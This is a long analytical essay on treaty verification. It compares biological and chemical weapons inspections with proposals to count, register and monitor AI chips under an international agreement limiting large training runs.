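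Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. The spores therefore came through the air from Compound 19, probably that Monday.

The scientists did this without seeing the laboratory's records, but their evidence could not show what the laboratory had been doing. Laboratory officials told the Russian press that they had been developing a better vaccine, and the scientists left open both the purpose of the work and the cause of the leak. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

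The outside world learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, left in 1989, and another senior scientist followed in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, though Russian officials have since denied it again. Most public information is about Biopreparat, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the military part as larger, more important and still unknown to outsiders.

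### What routine inspection would have caught

If the BWC had required regular inspections of declared laboratories, as the IAEA conducts at nuclear plants, the Soviet government would probably have declared many of Biopreparat's institutes, since they were supposed to be civilian. The inspectors would then have been in the right buildings, but they would have seen fermenters, dangerous bacteria and protective suits, all of which a vaccine institute might need.

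Samples would also have been less useful than they are in nuclear plants. In 2003 a few particles of highly enriched uranium contradicted what Iran had declared. But traces of anthrax in an institute that had declared anthrax vaccine research would only have confirmed the declaration. A sample could still have exposed a lie if it contained an undeclared organism. Inspectors might also have asked why an institute needed so much equipment, or where all its vaccines had gone. Bad answers would have been grounds for suspicion, but a government's claim that it was preparing for an epidemic would have been hard to refute.

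Inspectors who reached the military sites could have found stronger evidence. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a few large weapons programmes had recognisable features, such as stockpiles and delivery systems, and the Soviet armed forces had an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea. But a government that was cheating was unlikely to declare its stockpiles, so routine visits would probably have missed them. Nuclear safeguards had the same weakness in Iraq. The problem peculiar to biology is that inspectors could have visited the right laboratory every month and still not known what it was for.

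Visits can fail to reassure an honest state's rivals for the same reason. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former weapons laboratories being converted to cancer research. Their leader, the Soviet health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later told Zilinskas and a co-author that the KGB had taught them that the American programme was still running. In one version, the work had moved to universities and private companies, which a tour of the old buildings could not have disproved.

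The Soviet visitors may not have wanted to be convinced, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth. The United States had also encouraged the suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological weapons programme.

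### How well the theory fits

Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves, already knowing which negotiations had succeeded. Readers can check the scores against the published rules and case studies, but some scores are generous to the theory. One of the five episodes in the dead zone is motor vehicles, meaning mostly pickup trucks with guns mounted on the back. Vaynman and Volpe count the absence of a treaty on these vehicles as strong support for the theory, but they mention no government that ever proposed one. They warn that adding semiconductors and electricity to the data would have made the theory look better than it should, because governments have had little reason to limit either, but that seems just as true of pickup trucks.

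The dates for biotechnology are a bigger problem. Vaynman and Volpe place it in the dead zone from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But by their own account, its uses multiplied only from 1973, when researchers learned to modify living organisms. Governments had signed the BWC the year before, when the technology was still much less widespread. Vaynman and Volpe say the drafters saw the growth coming, and drug companies were already mass-producing antibiotics. Even so, the theory better explains why later attempts to add inspections failed than why the original treaty had none.

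The theory also has trouble explaining why the BWC exists, since it predicts that agreements in the dead zone are nearly impossible. Vaynman and Volpe rate the case as only moderate support. They suggest that the United States had given up its own biological weapons because it considered them almost useless militarily, and so assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. They think the United States might never have accepted such a weak treaty if it had understood Soviet intentions better. This account is plausible, but it relies on a political misjudgement and has little to do with the technology.

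Vaynman and Volpe also use politics to explain the case of chemical weapons. They give chemical technology the same scores as biotechnology after 1953, yet the chemical treaty has inspections. They attribute this difference to how much each industry had to hide and how hard it resisted. They reasonably ask what difference technology makes if all other causes are equal, and don't claim that it decides everything. But other causes were not equal in these cases, and 29 episodes are too few to show how much of the result was due to technology. Daley finds the theory useful but also says that technology was not the only reason the BWC still has no verification system, and points to political disputes that helped defeat a later protocol.

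### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that a military AI system will probably look like a civilian one, with any signs of its purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. They also expect AI to spread through so many weapons and products that governments would refuse this access, for fear that even a brief look would expose other secrets. They suggest that governments try to limit what states do with AI instead of what they possess. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did this for chemical and biological weapons, banning their use in war while leaving states free to make them. The disadvantage is that other governments can respond only after the damage is done.

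This forecast goes beyond their evidence. Their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not technologies that only make other weapons work better. They describe AI as that kind of technology, so their rules for inclusion would have excluded most of it. Cyber weapons are the closest comparison in the data, and their record does support a gloomy forecast, but they are only one case.

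A technology's position can also change, as it did for rockets, and may depend on which part of the technology an agreement limits. A line in a settings file is extremely hard to distinguish. Daley puts large clusters of AI chips somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The same cluster may serve a company, a spy agency and an army, but it is also an industrial site with thousands of chips and needs power and cooling that outsiders can see.

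## The view that governments chose not to verify biology

Governments spent much of the 1990s designing inspections for biological laboratories, and they had a complete draft when the talks collapsed in 2001. Many of the draft's supporters therefore believe that the BWC has no verification system because governments, above all the United States, decided against one. They accept that germs are harder to track than plutonium, but they think the proposed inspections would have been much better than none, and that governments rejected them largely for reasons that had little to do with germs. If they are right, we can learn less from the biological record about whether inspectors can cope with a technology they can't count, and AI agreements will depend more on what governments want.

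### A treaty without inspectors

British diplomats proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in 1968, and conceded from the start that nobody could verify it in the usual sense. Their 1969 draft included one check, in which the UN Secretary-General would investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons that November and backed the idea of a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover chemical weapons too, but gave way in March 1971. That August the two superpowers presented identical drafts, which left out the investigations Britain had proposed.

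Under the resulting treaty, a state that suspects a violation can consult the other side or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China can each veto any action. No state complained to the Council until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the request failed.

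The decision to leave out inspections fits both explanations. The Soviet Union generally refused to let foreign arms inspectors onto its territory until the mid-1980s, and the Americans saw little military value in the weapons they had given up, so neither had much reason to push for inspections. But the British, who wanted a treaty most, doubted that inspections would work. Dropping the investigations of alleged attacks looks more like a choice, because investigators can find out why people are dying without monitoring every laboratory in the country.

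Members later tried to make up for the lack of inspections with voluntary annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and defensive research. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) found that 60 of the 189 members had reported every year since 2020, while 35 had never reported by mid-2025. It attributed the low participation mainly to a shortage of staff and administrative capacity, and less to political resistance, so some gaps in the system were not deliberate choices by governments.

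### VEREX and the trilateral visits

After the Gulf War of 1991 drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons, several governments wanted to negotiate a verification system, but the United States blocked them. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), by a former deputy head of the American delegation, the United States argued that verification would be extraordinarily difficult at best, and that an international body certainly couldn't do it. As a compromise, it accepted a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study possible measures from a purely scientific and technical standpoint.

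VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and evaluated 21 measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as collecting declarations, watching sites by satellite, and following scientific publications and trade in equipment. Others required access to a site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples, examining workers medically, and leaving instruments running in a plant. According to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022), the experts concluded that combinations of these measures would strengthen the treaty, but warned that some of the technology was immature or not yet on the market. Ward dismisses the experts' results as vague and thinks the exercise mostly gave supporters of inspections something to do until American policy changed.

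Combining measures matters because a single piece of biological evidence, such as anthrax in a vaccine laboratory, is often ambiguous. If inspectors know how much vaccine the laboratory makes, how much nutrient it buys to feed its bacteria, and how big its fermenters are, they can check whether these facts fit together. If the laboratory buys enough nutrient for a hundred times its declared output, the staff have something to explain, even though each fact looks innocent by itself. UN inspectors in Iraq became good at spotting such inconsistencies. The method is better at raising suspicion than at proving guilt, because the staff might still have an innocent explanation.

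Meanwhile, three governments were trying out real inspections. In September 1992, after Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violation, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open their civilian biological sites to one another, with military sites to follow. British and American teams visited several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. At Pokrov, a plant that supposedly made veterinary vaccines, they saw bunkers hardened against nuclear attack. Russian teams visited American and British sites in return, including plants of the drug company Pfizer.

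The visits stopped before inspectors reached any military laboratory. The three governments could not agree on the terms of access, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s. This supports the view that politics was to blame, since inspectors had shown they could enter sensitive buildings and notice odd things there. But their observations did not settle whether Russia was still working on weapons, and American suspicions continued for the rest of the decade.

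### What the draft protocol required

President Clinton's administration shared the earlier doubts about verification but thought more openness could still deter cheating. In 1994 it joined other governments in setting up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol to add to the treaty. The group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. By the spring of 2001 its working text ran to 343 pages, with more than a thousand pairs of square brackets around disputed words. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise.

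Under Tóth's text, each state would have declared the sites of most use to a weapons programme. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) cites an estimate that a typical European country would have had to declare only tens of sites. Staff of a new international organisation would have visited some of these sites, chosen at random. If a declaration raised questions or seemed to omit a site, the staff could have asked for a clarification visit. A state could also have requested an investigation, the protocol's equivalent of a challenge inspection, at a suspected weapons site or after a suspicious outbreak of disease.

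Visitors could not have taken samples on ordinary visits, and the host would have controlled what they saw. Rosenberg explains in *Allergic Reaction*, a defence of the protocol written shortly before the American decision, that nobody expected visitors to find conclusive proof of a violation. Their job was to raise or remove suspicions so that governments could direct their own intelligence gathering to the right places.

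Rosenberg borrows an argument from Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence. A government starting a weapons programme would like to hide it in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment and run fermenters without attracting attention. If it has to declare the plant and accept visits, it may decide the risk is too high and move the work to a secret site. But a secret site is harder to supply and has no innocent explanation if someone finds it. The visits could therefore be useful even if the visitors found nothing.

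This is a good answer to the problem that civilian and military laboratories look alike, because inspectors wouldn't have to tell them apart by sight. It works less well against a government confident enough to show visitors around its cover institute, as the Soviet Union might have been.

### The American objections about detection

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. The United States had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. A list of declared sites would therefore be an almost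 random selection, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those sites. Most visits would also take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating.

How much this matters depends on the size of the programme. Suppose a large country declares 100 sites and inspectors visit five of them at random each year. If one site is a cover for weapons work, the inspectors have a 5% chance of visiting it in any year. If 20 sites are covers, as might be the case in a programme on the Soviet scale, they have a 68% chance of visiting at least one within a year and 90% within two. Random visits would have been a poor way to find a small programme. They would very probably have taken inspectors inside a large one, although the inspectors would still have had to notice something wrong.

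Supporters replied that Mahley was judging the protocol by a standard it was never meant to meet. The United States considers a treaty verifiable if violations can be detected with high confidence before they become a military threat. Rosenberg points out that Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that the protocol would not achieve this and that its aim was to make cheating more complicated. Pearson and his co-authors add that the protocol should have been compared with the BWC alone, which provided for no visits and no way to investigate a suspected site. Nuclear safeguards don't always meet the American standard either, for example in material accounting at large reprocessing plants, but governments kept them.

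The United States had also helped to make the protocol weak. Rosenberg reports that American negotiators insisted on exemptions for biodefence sites, and in 2001 opposed declarations of production plants other than vaccine plants. They were responsible for the ban on sampling during visits and for the host's control over access. They also had the purpose of random visits changed from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to increasing confidence in their consistency. Most other Western governments wanted a stronger text but had given way to keep American support.

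However, these concessions don't show that a stronger protocol would have caught cheats. Other countries reported 12 trial visits during the negotiations, and all the reports concluded that visits would increase confidence and that hosts could protect their secrets. But the hosts had agreed to take part and presumably had no weapons to hide. Such trials can show whether an honest laboratory can tolerate a visit, but not how often inspectors would detect cheating at a dishonest one. American officials never published the analysis behind their claim that even the most intrusive inspections would fail.

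### Trade secrets, biodefence and export controls

Mahley's other objections were about the harm inspections would do to the United States, no matter how good the inspectors were at finding weapons. One concerned trade secrets. He argued that companies would have to hide more than their microbes and recipes, because a plant's capacity reveals the size of its market and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. If a company covered up too much, competitors or hostile governments could accuse it of hiding weapons.

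Rosenberg replied that the declarations required no confidential information and that American drug plants already underwent far more intrusive inspections by their own government and by countries that bought their products. Ten months earlier, Mahley had told Congress that the effect on American sites "should be manageable". The comparison with drug regulators isn't perfect, since companies have a commercial reason to let them in and they don't work for an organisation that also employs citizens of rival states. But the trade-secrets objection seems weak, because the text let the host decide what visitors saw.

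The objection about biodefence was stronger. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most to expose. Mahley said that declarations covering all such work would put secrets at unbearable risk, while exemptions would let cheats hide their work. This is a clear case of the transparency–security trade-off, because a list of the germs a country is preparing vaccines against is also a guide to the germs it has no vaccine for.

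Six weeks after Mahley's speech, American newspapers revealed some of what the government had kept secret. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether a terrorist could do the same, and the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials described the projects as defensive, which the treaty allows, but they would still have been awkward to explain to an inspector. This helps to show why Washington resisted declarations. The Nevada factory also gave some support to Mahley's point about detection, because it showed that the equipment in a germ weapons plant could look ordinary.

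The last major dispute was over export controls. The Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western countries, coordinates restrictions on the sale of equipment and materials that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted the protocol to abolish it. Proposals in the working text could have forced a government that refused an export licence to defend its decision before a panel of experts, and Ward feared that it would have to reveal its intelligence sources to win. Tóth left these proposals out of his compromise text, which Rosenberg notes contained only export guidelines that each state could apply as it saw fit. Mahley's objection was therefore a fair reply to Iran's demands but a much weaker reason to reject the compromise.

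The strongest evidence for a political explanation may be that American policy kept changing while biology stayed much the same. The United States blocked negotiations in 1991, in 1994 proposed a binding system with short-notice visits to government, commercial and academic sites, and in 2001 rejected a weaker version. Biotechnology grew over those ten years, but the White House changed more. Ward adds that officials were split throughout the Clinton years between those who wanted to copy the inspections of chemical plants and those who thought biology too different, so the United States never led these talks as it had led others.

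### Whether other governments would have agreed

Ward disputes that the United States killed the protocol. He argues that the talks would have failed anyway because every decision required consensus and several governments wanted to use the protocol to weaken the treaty. He reports that Russia's demands for definitions led an exasperated Canadian delegate to ask whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it didn't know what the words meant. Russian negotiators also proposed threshold quantities of germs, below which a site would count as innocent. These thresholds would have resembled the IAEA's significant quantity, but a laboratory could have kept a legal amount and grown enough for a weapon within days.

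Russia also wanted to bar evidence from defectors, who had exposed the Soviet programme, and opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks. When the Americans pointed out that nobody could then investigate an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation again blamed the anthrax deaths there on tainted meat. China also opposed outbreak investigations, and Pakistan wanted states to be able to refuse a challenge on national security grounds.

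Many developing countries had a different complaint: they felt that richer members had not kept the BWC's promise of cooperation in peaceful biology. They wanted the protocol to provide money, training and easier access to technology. One of their proposals would have reduced the number of random visits in any year with many requests for technical assistance, so that in the extreme case inspectors would have spent the whole year giving advice.

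Pearson and his co-authors describe a much more hopeful situation, in which speakers representing, by their count, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states said in the days before Mahley's statement that Tóth's text should be the basis for a final agreement. But it is easier to agree on a starting text than on a treaty, and in May a group including China, Iran and Pakistan had asked to go back to the old text with all its brackets. The United States certainly ended the talks, but it is much less clear whether they would otherwise have succeeded. If Ward is right, the blame belongs to several governments rather than one, though the failure would still be political.

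Ward also thinks that biology itself was a large part of the problem, because a government could grow enough agent in a single room shortly before an attack without ever keeping a stockpile. He concludes that the protocol could not have solved the problem.

### What the chemical treaty shows

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, is the best evidence that an industry with both civilian and military uses can accept inspections. Phosgene was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, and companies now use it to make plastics. A plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it. Sites that produce more than 200 tonnes may be routinely inspected to check that their activities match the declaration. The treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out more than 200 industrial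 inspections in a normal year. It also oversaw the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which ended in 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile.

Some companies would have come under both the chemical and the biological systems. Rosenberg notes that the chemical treaty covers toxins and most factories that make medicines by chemical means, and that Tóth's text was less intrusive than that treaty. It is hard to see why such a company could protect its secrets from chemical inspectors but not from biological ones.

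Politics helps explain why the chemical industry cooperated. Revill and his co-authors quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, who thinks chemical companies felt some "historical guilt" about their part in making weapons. Drug companies had no such history. The chemical industry also helped design the rules for protecting confidential information. George H. W. Bush pushed for the chemical weapons treaty both as vice-president and as president, while the biological protocol never had a comparable supporter in Washington.

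Mahley argued that the comparison was misleading because chemical weapons need particular ingredients, which only a limited number of plants make. The ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so the plants need recognisable equipment, and an undeclared plant is immediately suspicious. But almost any biological site of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work. This seems right, and it gives chemical inspectors some of the advantages of nuclear ones. A rule that starts at 30 tonnes makes sense for phosgene, but less sense for a pathogen, which can be grown from a small sample. The chemical treaty is therefore good evidence that companies can tolerate inspections, but weaker evidence that biological inspectors would find what they were looking for.

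Even with these advantages, chemical inspectors have had trouble with governments that lie. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International teams oversaw their removal and destruction, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. Syria amended its declaration many times, and the OPCW still did not consider it complete when the government fell in December 2024.

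No state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection. None did so over Syria, or after a former Russian spy was poisoned in England in 2018 with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, only months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its last declared chemical weapons. A government that requests such an inspection risks public embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and the suspected state has some time to remove evidence before they arrive. Challenge inspections, which were meant for the hardest cases, are therefore untested, and routine inspections mostly check companies that have no violations to hide.

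### The talks since 2022

For two decades after 2001, BWC members could not agree to reopen negotiations on verification. In 2022 they set up a working group to consider measures on seven topics, including verification, scientific advice and help for developing countries, and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates spent part of a week in February 2026 on two paragraphs about verification and settled neither in open session. In one, they disagreed over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", because some think only binding measures can work and don't want the word "possible" to suggest otherwise.

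The other dispute was over what to verify. The United States wanted to focus on the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many other governments wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise of cooperation in peaceful biology, so that inspectors could also check whether rich countries were sharing their technology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress in August on a scientific advisory body but remained deeply divided over export controls. These disputes are much the same as in the 1990s, and none of them is about whether inspectors could recognise a weapon.

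The American position has since changed, at least in public. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sees the speech as a political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes the apparent reversal after more than twenty years of American opposition, but finds little substance in the proposal.

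Smith and her co-authors think AI could help analysts search scientific papers, satellite images and members' annual reports for patterns that deserve a closer look. It could not determine whether a state was complying, because the data are patchy and peaceful research often looks the same as prohibited research. The BWC has no agency to check the AI's findings and no agreed way for the accused state to contest them. AI could produce more alarms than any human team, but without a right to visit the sites, governments would be no better able to resolve them than they are now. Smith and her co-authors found in March 2026 that the idea had not moved beyond exploratory discussion.

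Some scientists would grade compliance on a scale instead of demanding a clear verdict. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, build on the VEREX measures and propose a scale from full compliance to deliberate violation. A country that fell short because it lacked trained staff or proper laboratories would get help instead of an accusation. This might appeal to developing countries, but a government secretly making weapons would also prefer to be graded as short of staff rather than as a violator.

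The working group's last scheduled session before a review conference in 2027 opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the final report. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop and that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). On verification, delegates had broadly agreed by February only that the 2027 conference should set up another working group to discuss it.

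## The view that AI chips can be counted as nuclear material is

Many researchers think inspectors could count AI chips much as they count plutonium and enriched uranium. Nobody could track every copy of a model's weights, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive physical objects that few companies know how to make. Having something to count matters if biological weapons have no verification system partly because inspectors can't count germs.

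### Why chips are easier to track than most technology

The best argument for this view is that few companies make the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI, relied on this argument when it drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines these plants need. Inspectors at a fairly small number of factories could therefore see most new AI chips before they were sold, although China is now building its own supply chain.

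The chips also use a lot of electricity. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers commonly use as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its transmission lines, substations and waste heat.

Chips are the only thing AI developers need that is both specialised and bulky. Baker and colleagues considered tracking other inputs, such as electricity or algorithms, but electricity has too many other uses, and an algorithm takes up almost no space.

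### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. An H100 chip can theoretically do 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable estimate of useful work.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

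A developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. The chips would draw about 22 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling.

In this comparison, 2.9 million chip-days is roughly equivalent to a significant quantity of nuclear material. But a bomb takes about 8 kg of plutonium no matter how long the builder works on it, whereas an AI developer could replace 32,000 chips running for 90 days with 8,000 running for a year. The number of chips that inspectors can safely overlook therefore depends on how long a cheat is willing to wait.

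It depends even more on the limit. The European Union already requires developers to notify it about models trained with more than about 10²⁵ FLOP, as the forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* points out. The institute's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold, and how hard the drafters think each cluster would be to find.

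| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | 1 month | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1 month | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.07 MW | 9.5 months | 79 years | Starting to get difficult |
| 16 | 0.01 MW | 5 years | 495 years | Challenging |

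Chips most resemble uranium when the limit is high, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, because a single site that could exceed it within a year would have to be large, and large sites are the easiest to find. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred chips in a back room could exceed it in less than a year. By the drafters' figures, which assume lower-precision arithmetic that is about two and a half times as fast, those chips would need only four months.

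### Registering the chips

The draft treaty sets out the most detailed register. It covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared buildings and list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

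Counting AI chips is close to how the IAEA tracks nuclear material, but it should be more exact because chips come in whole numbers. Plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, and measurements of it have errors. If a site should have 40,000 chips and inspectors find 39,990, ten are missing.

The hard part is establishing how many chips each owner has at the start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s, they could fill about 30 clusters of 32,000 chips each. The draft treaty estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

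These numbers overstate the problem. The million is a rough upper limit based on public information, and the chips missing from the records are not necessarily hidden. Governments could force sellers to disclose their sales records, and old records can answer many questions, as they did in South Africa. AI chips are also useful for only a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands, so if inspectors controlled new production, a hidden stock of chips would gradually become obsolete.

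In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe two ways to check that registered chips stay where they are. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras, which is possible now if the host lets them in. Or the chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close to the server. This would spare hosts many visits, but each chip would have to sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Current chips probably aren't secure enough to stop a government that wanted to extract the key.

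### Checking what registered chips are doing

A company can break a training limit without moving any chips, whereas a bomb-maker has to take plutonium out of the plant. Inspectors therefore have to count the chips and also account for how they are used over time.

Scher and Thiergart suggest first ruling out sites with too few chips, or the wrong kind, for a large training run. Each remaining site would keep a record of its work. Inspectors would confirm as much of the record as they could, for example by rerunning a sample of the work on trusted machines (recomputation). The owner would then have to show that the unconfirmed time was too short for a forbidden run.

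A site with 40,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-days available in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 2.9 million of them, so inspectors could rule one out by confirming how the chips were used for only about a fifth of that time. But the chips can still be used in the next quarter, so a developer could spread the run over a year, and inspectors would then have to confirm about 80% of the chips' time. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to confirm 99.8% over the same year, and small errors in their instruments could hide a violation.

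Another suggestion is to restrict the connections between chips. Training chips have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas sending out a text answer takes very little, so inspectors could allow fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips. This looks like a good safeguard for a high limit, because a group of that size would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But one group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in seven or eight months.

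Baker and colleagues want much fuller declarations. Anyone running thousands of AI chips for months would have to disclose the weights, code and data they used, through technology that hides the contents from the inspectors. Six layers of checks would then test these declarations. Three are technical:

- Security features in the chips would sign a record of what the chips ran, a form of attestation.
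- Devices attached to the network would record samples of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
- Sensors such as power meters would estimate how hard the chips had worked, while trusted computers reran parts of the declared work.

The other three layers are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Any one of the six could in principle expose any kind of cheating by itself, but some could fail together, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the people inspectors want to interview.

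The layers that rely on people could start soon, but most of the technical ones need technology that doesn't exist yet. Engineers would have to design network devices that both sides trust, and the most thorough version would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips. They would also need tests that detect when a developer has faked a training record. Some chips already have security features, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar ones, sometimes on small budgets. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion, and manufacturers have now made five times that many AI chips.

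Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could probably do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under their scheme, chips or network devices would produce fingerprints (called commitments) of the data they handled. The owner would then submit the data to a neutral data centre that the two sides had built and inspected together. Software there would check that the data matched the fingerprints and complied with the rules, and only the result would leave the centre. Inspectors would also examine and continuously monitor the hardware at every site. Harack and colleagues think manufacturers could produce suitable network devices within months, but new security features inside the chips would take years.

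This conclusion deserves some weight because Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that made the problem harder. They assumed that developers could split training across many sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that the rules would cover armies and intelligence agencies. Still, the conclusion is a forecast about machines that nobody has built at scale, and they say that little will happen without political will.

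Some agreements would also require governments to test finished models. Scher and Thiergart explained that the tester must know that the developer submitted the model it really uses, and the developer must know that the tester won't steal it. A sealed computing environment that ran only code both sides had approved could solve both problems. They expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a determined government. They also warned that the tests were immature, so inspectors might confirm that they had the right model without learning whether it was dangerous.

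### Finding undeclared sites

A government that wants to cheat could leave a data centre off its declaration. Scher and Thiergart would look for missing chips before looking for hidden buildings, because several modest sites can train one model together. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each would be enough for the 90-day run in the example, and the chips at each site would need less than 4 MW.

Baker and colleagues would also track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, by checking random samples. They propose building chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive a new licence, so that a hidden data centre would soon become useless. But this would only work for new chips, and inspectors would still have to find the old ones.

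The draft treaty combines all of these methods and sets a timetable for them. Inspectors would start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. They would begin with reports from owners and sales records, then interview builders and technicians, and look for unusual power use. The draft suggests visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned it into a data centre, because smelters and data centres use similar amounts of power. It estimates that the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips would take two years, even though governments would have to register them within 120 days.

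Civilian researchers already run such searches without anyone's permission. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses satellite images and building permits to map American data centres and estimate their power and cost, according to TechSpot. But Epoch AI says its map misses many sites below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The 32,000 chips in the example would probably draw well under 100 MW, even with cooling. Epoch AI also says that studying a building may not reveal who is using the computers inside. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can intercept communications, and according to the draft treaty, they could probably find sites of about 10,000 chips.

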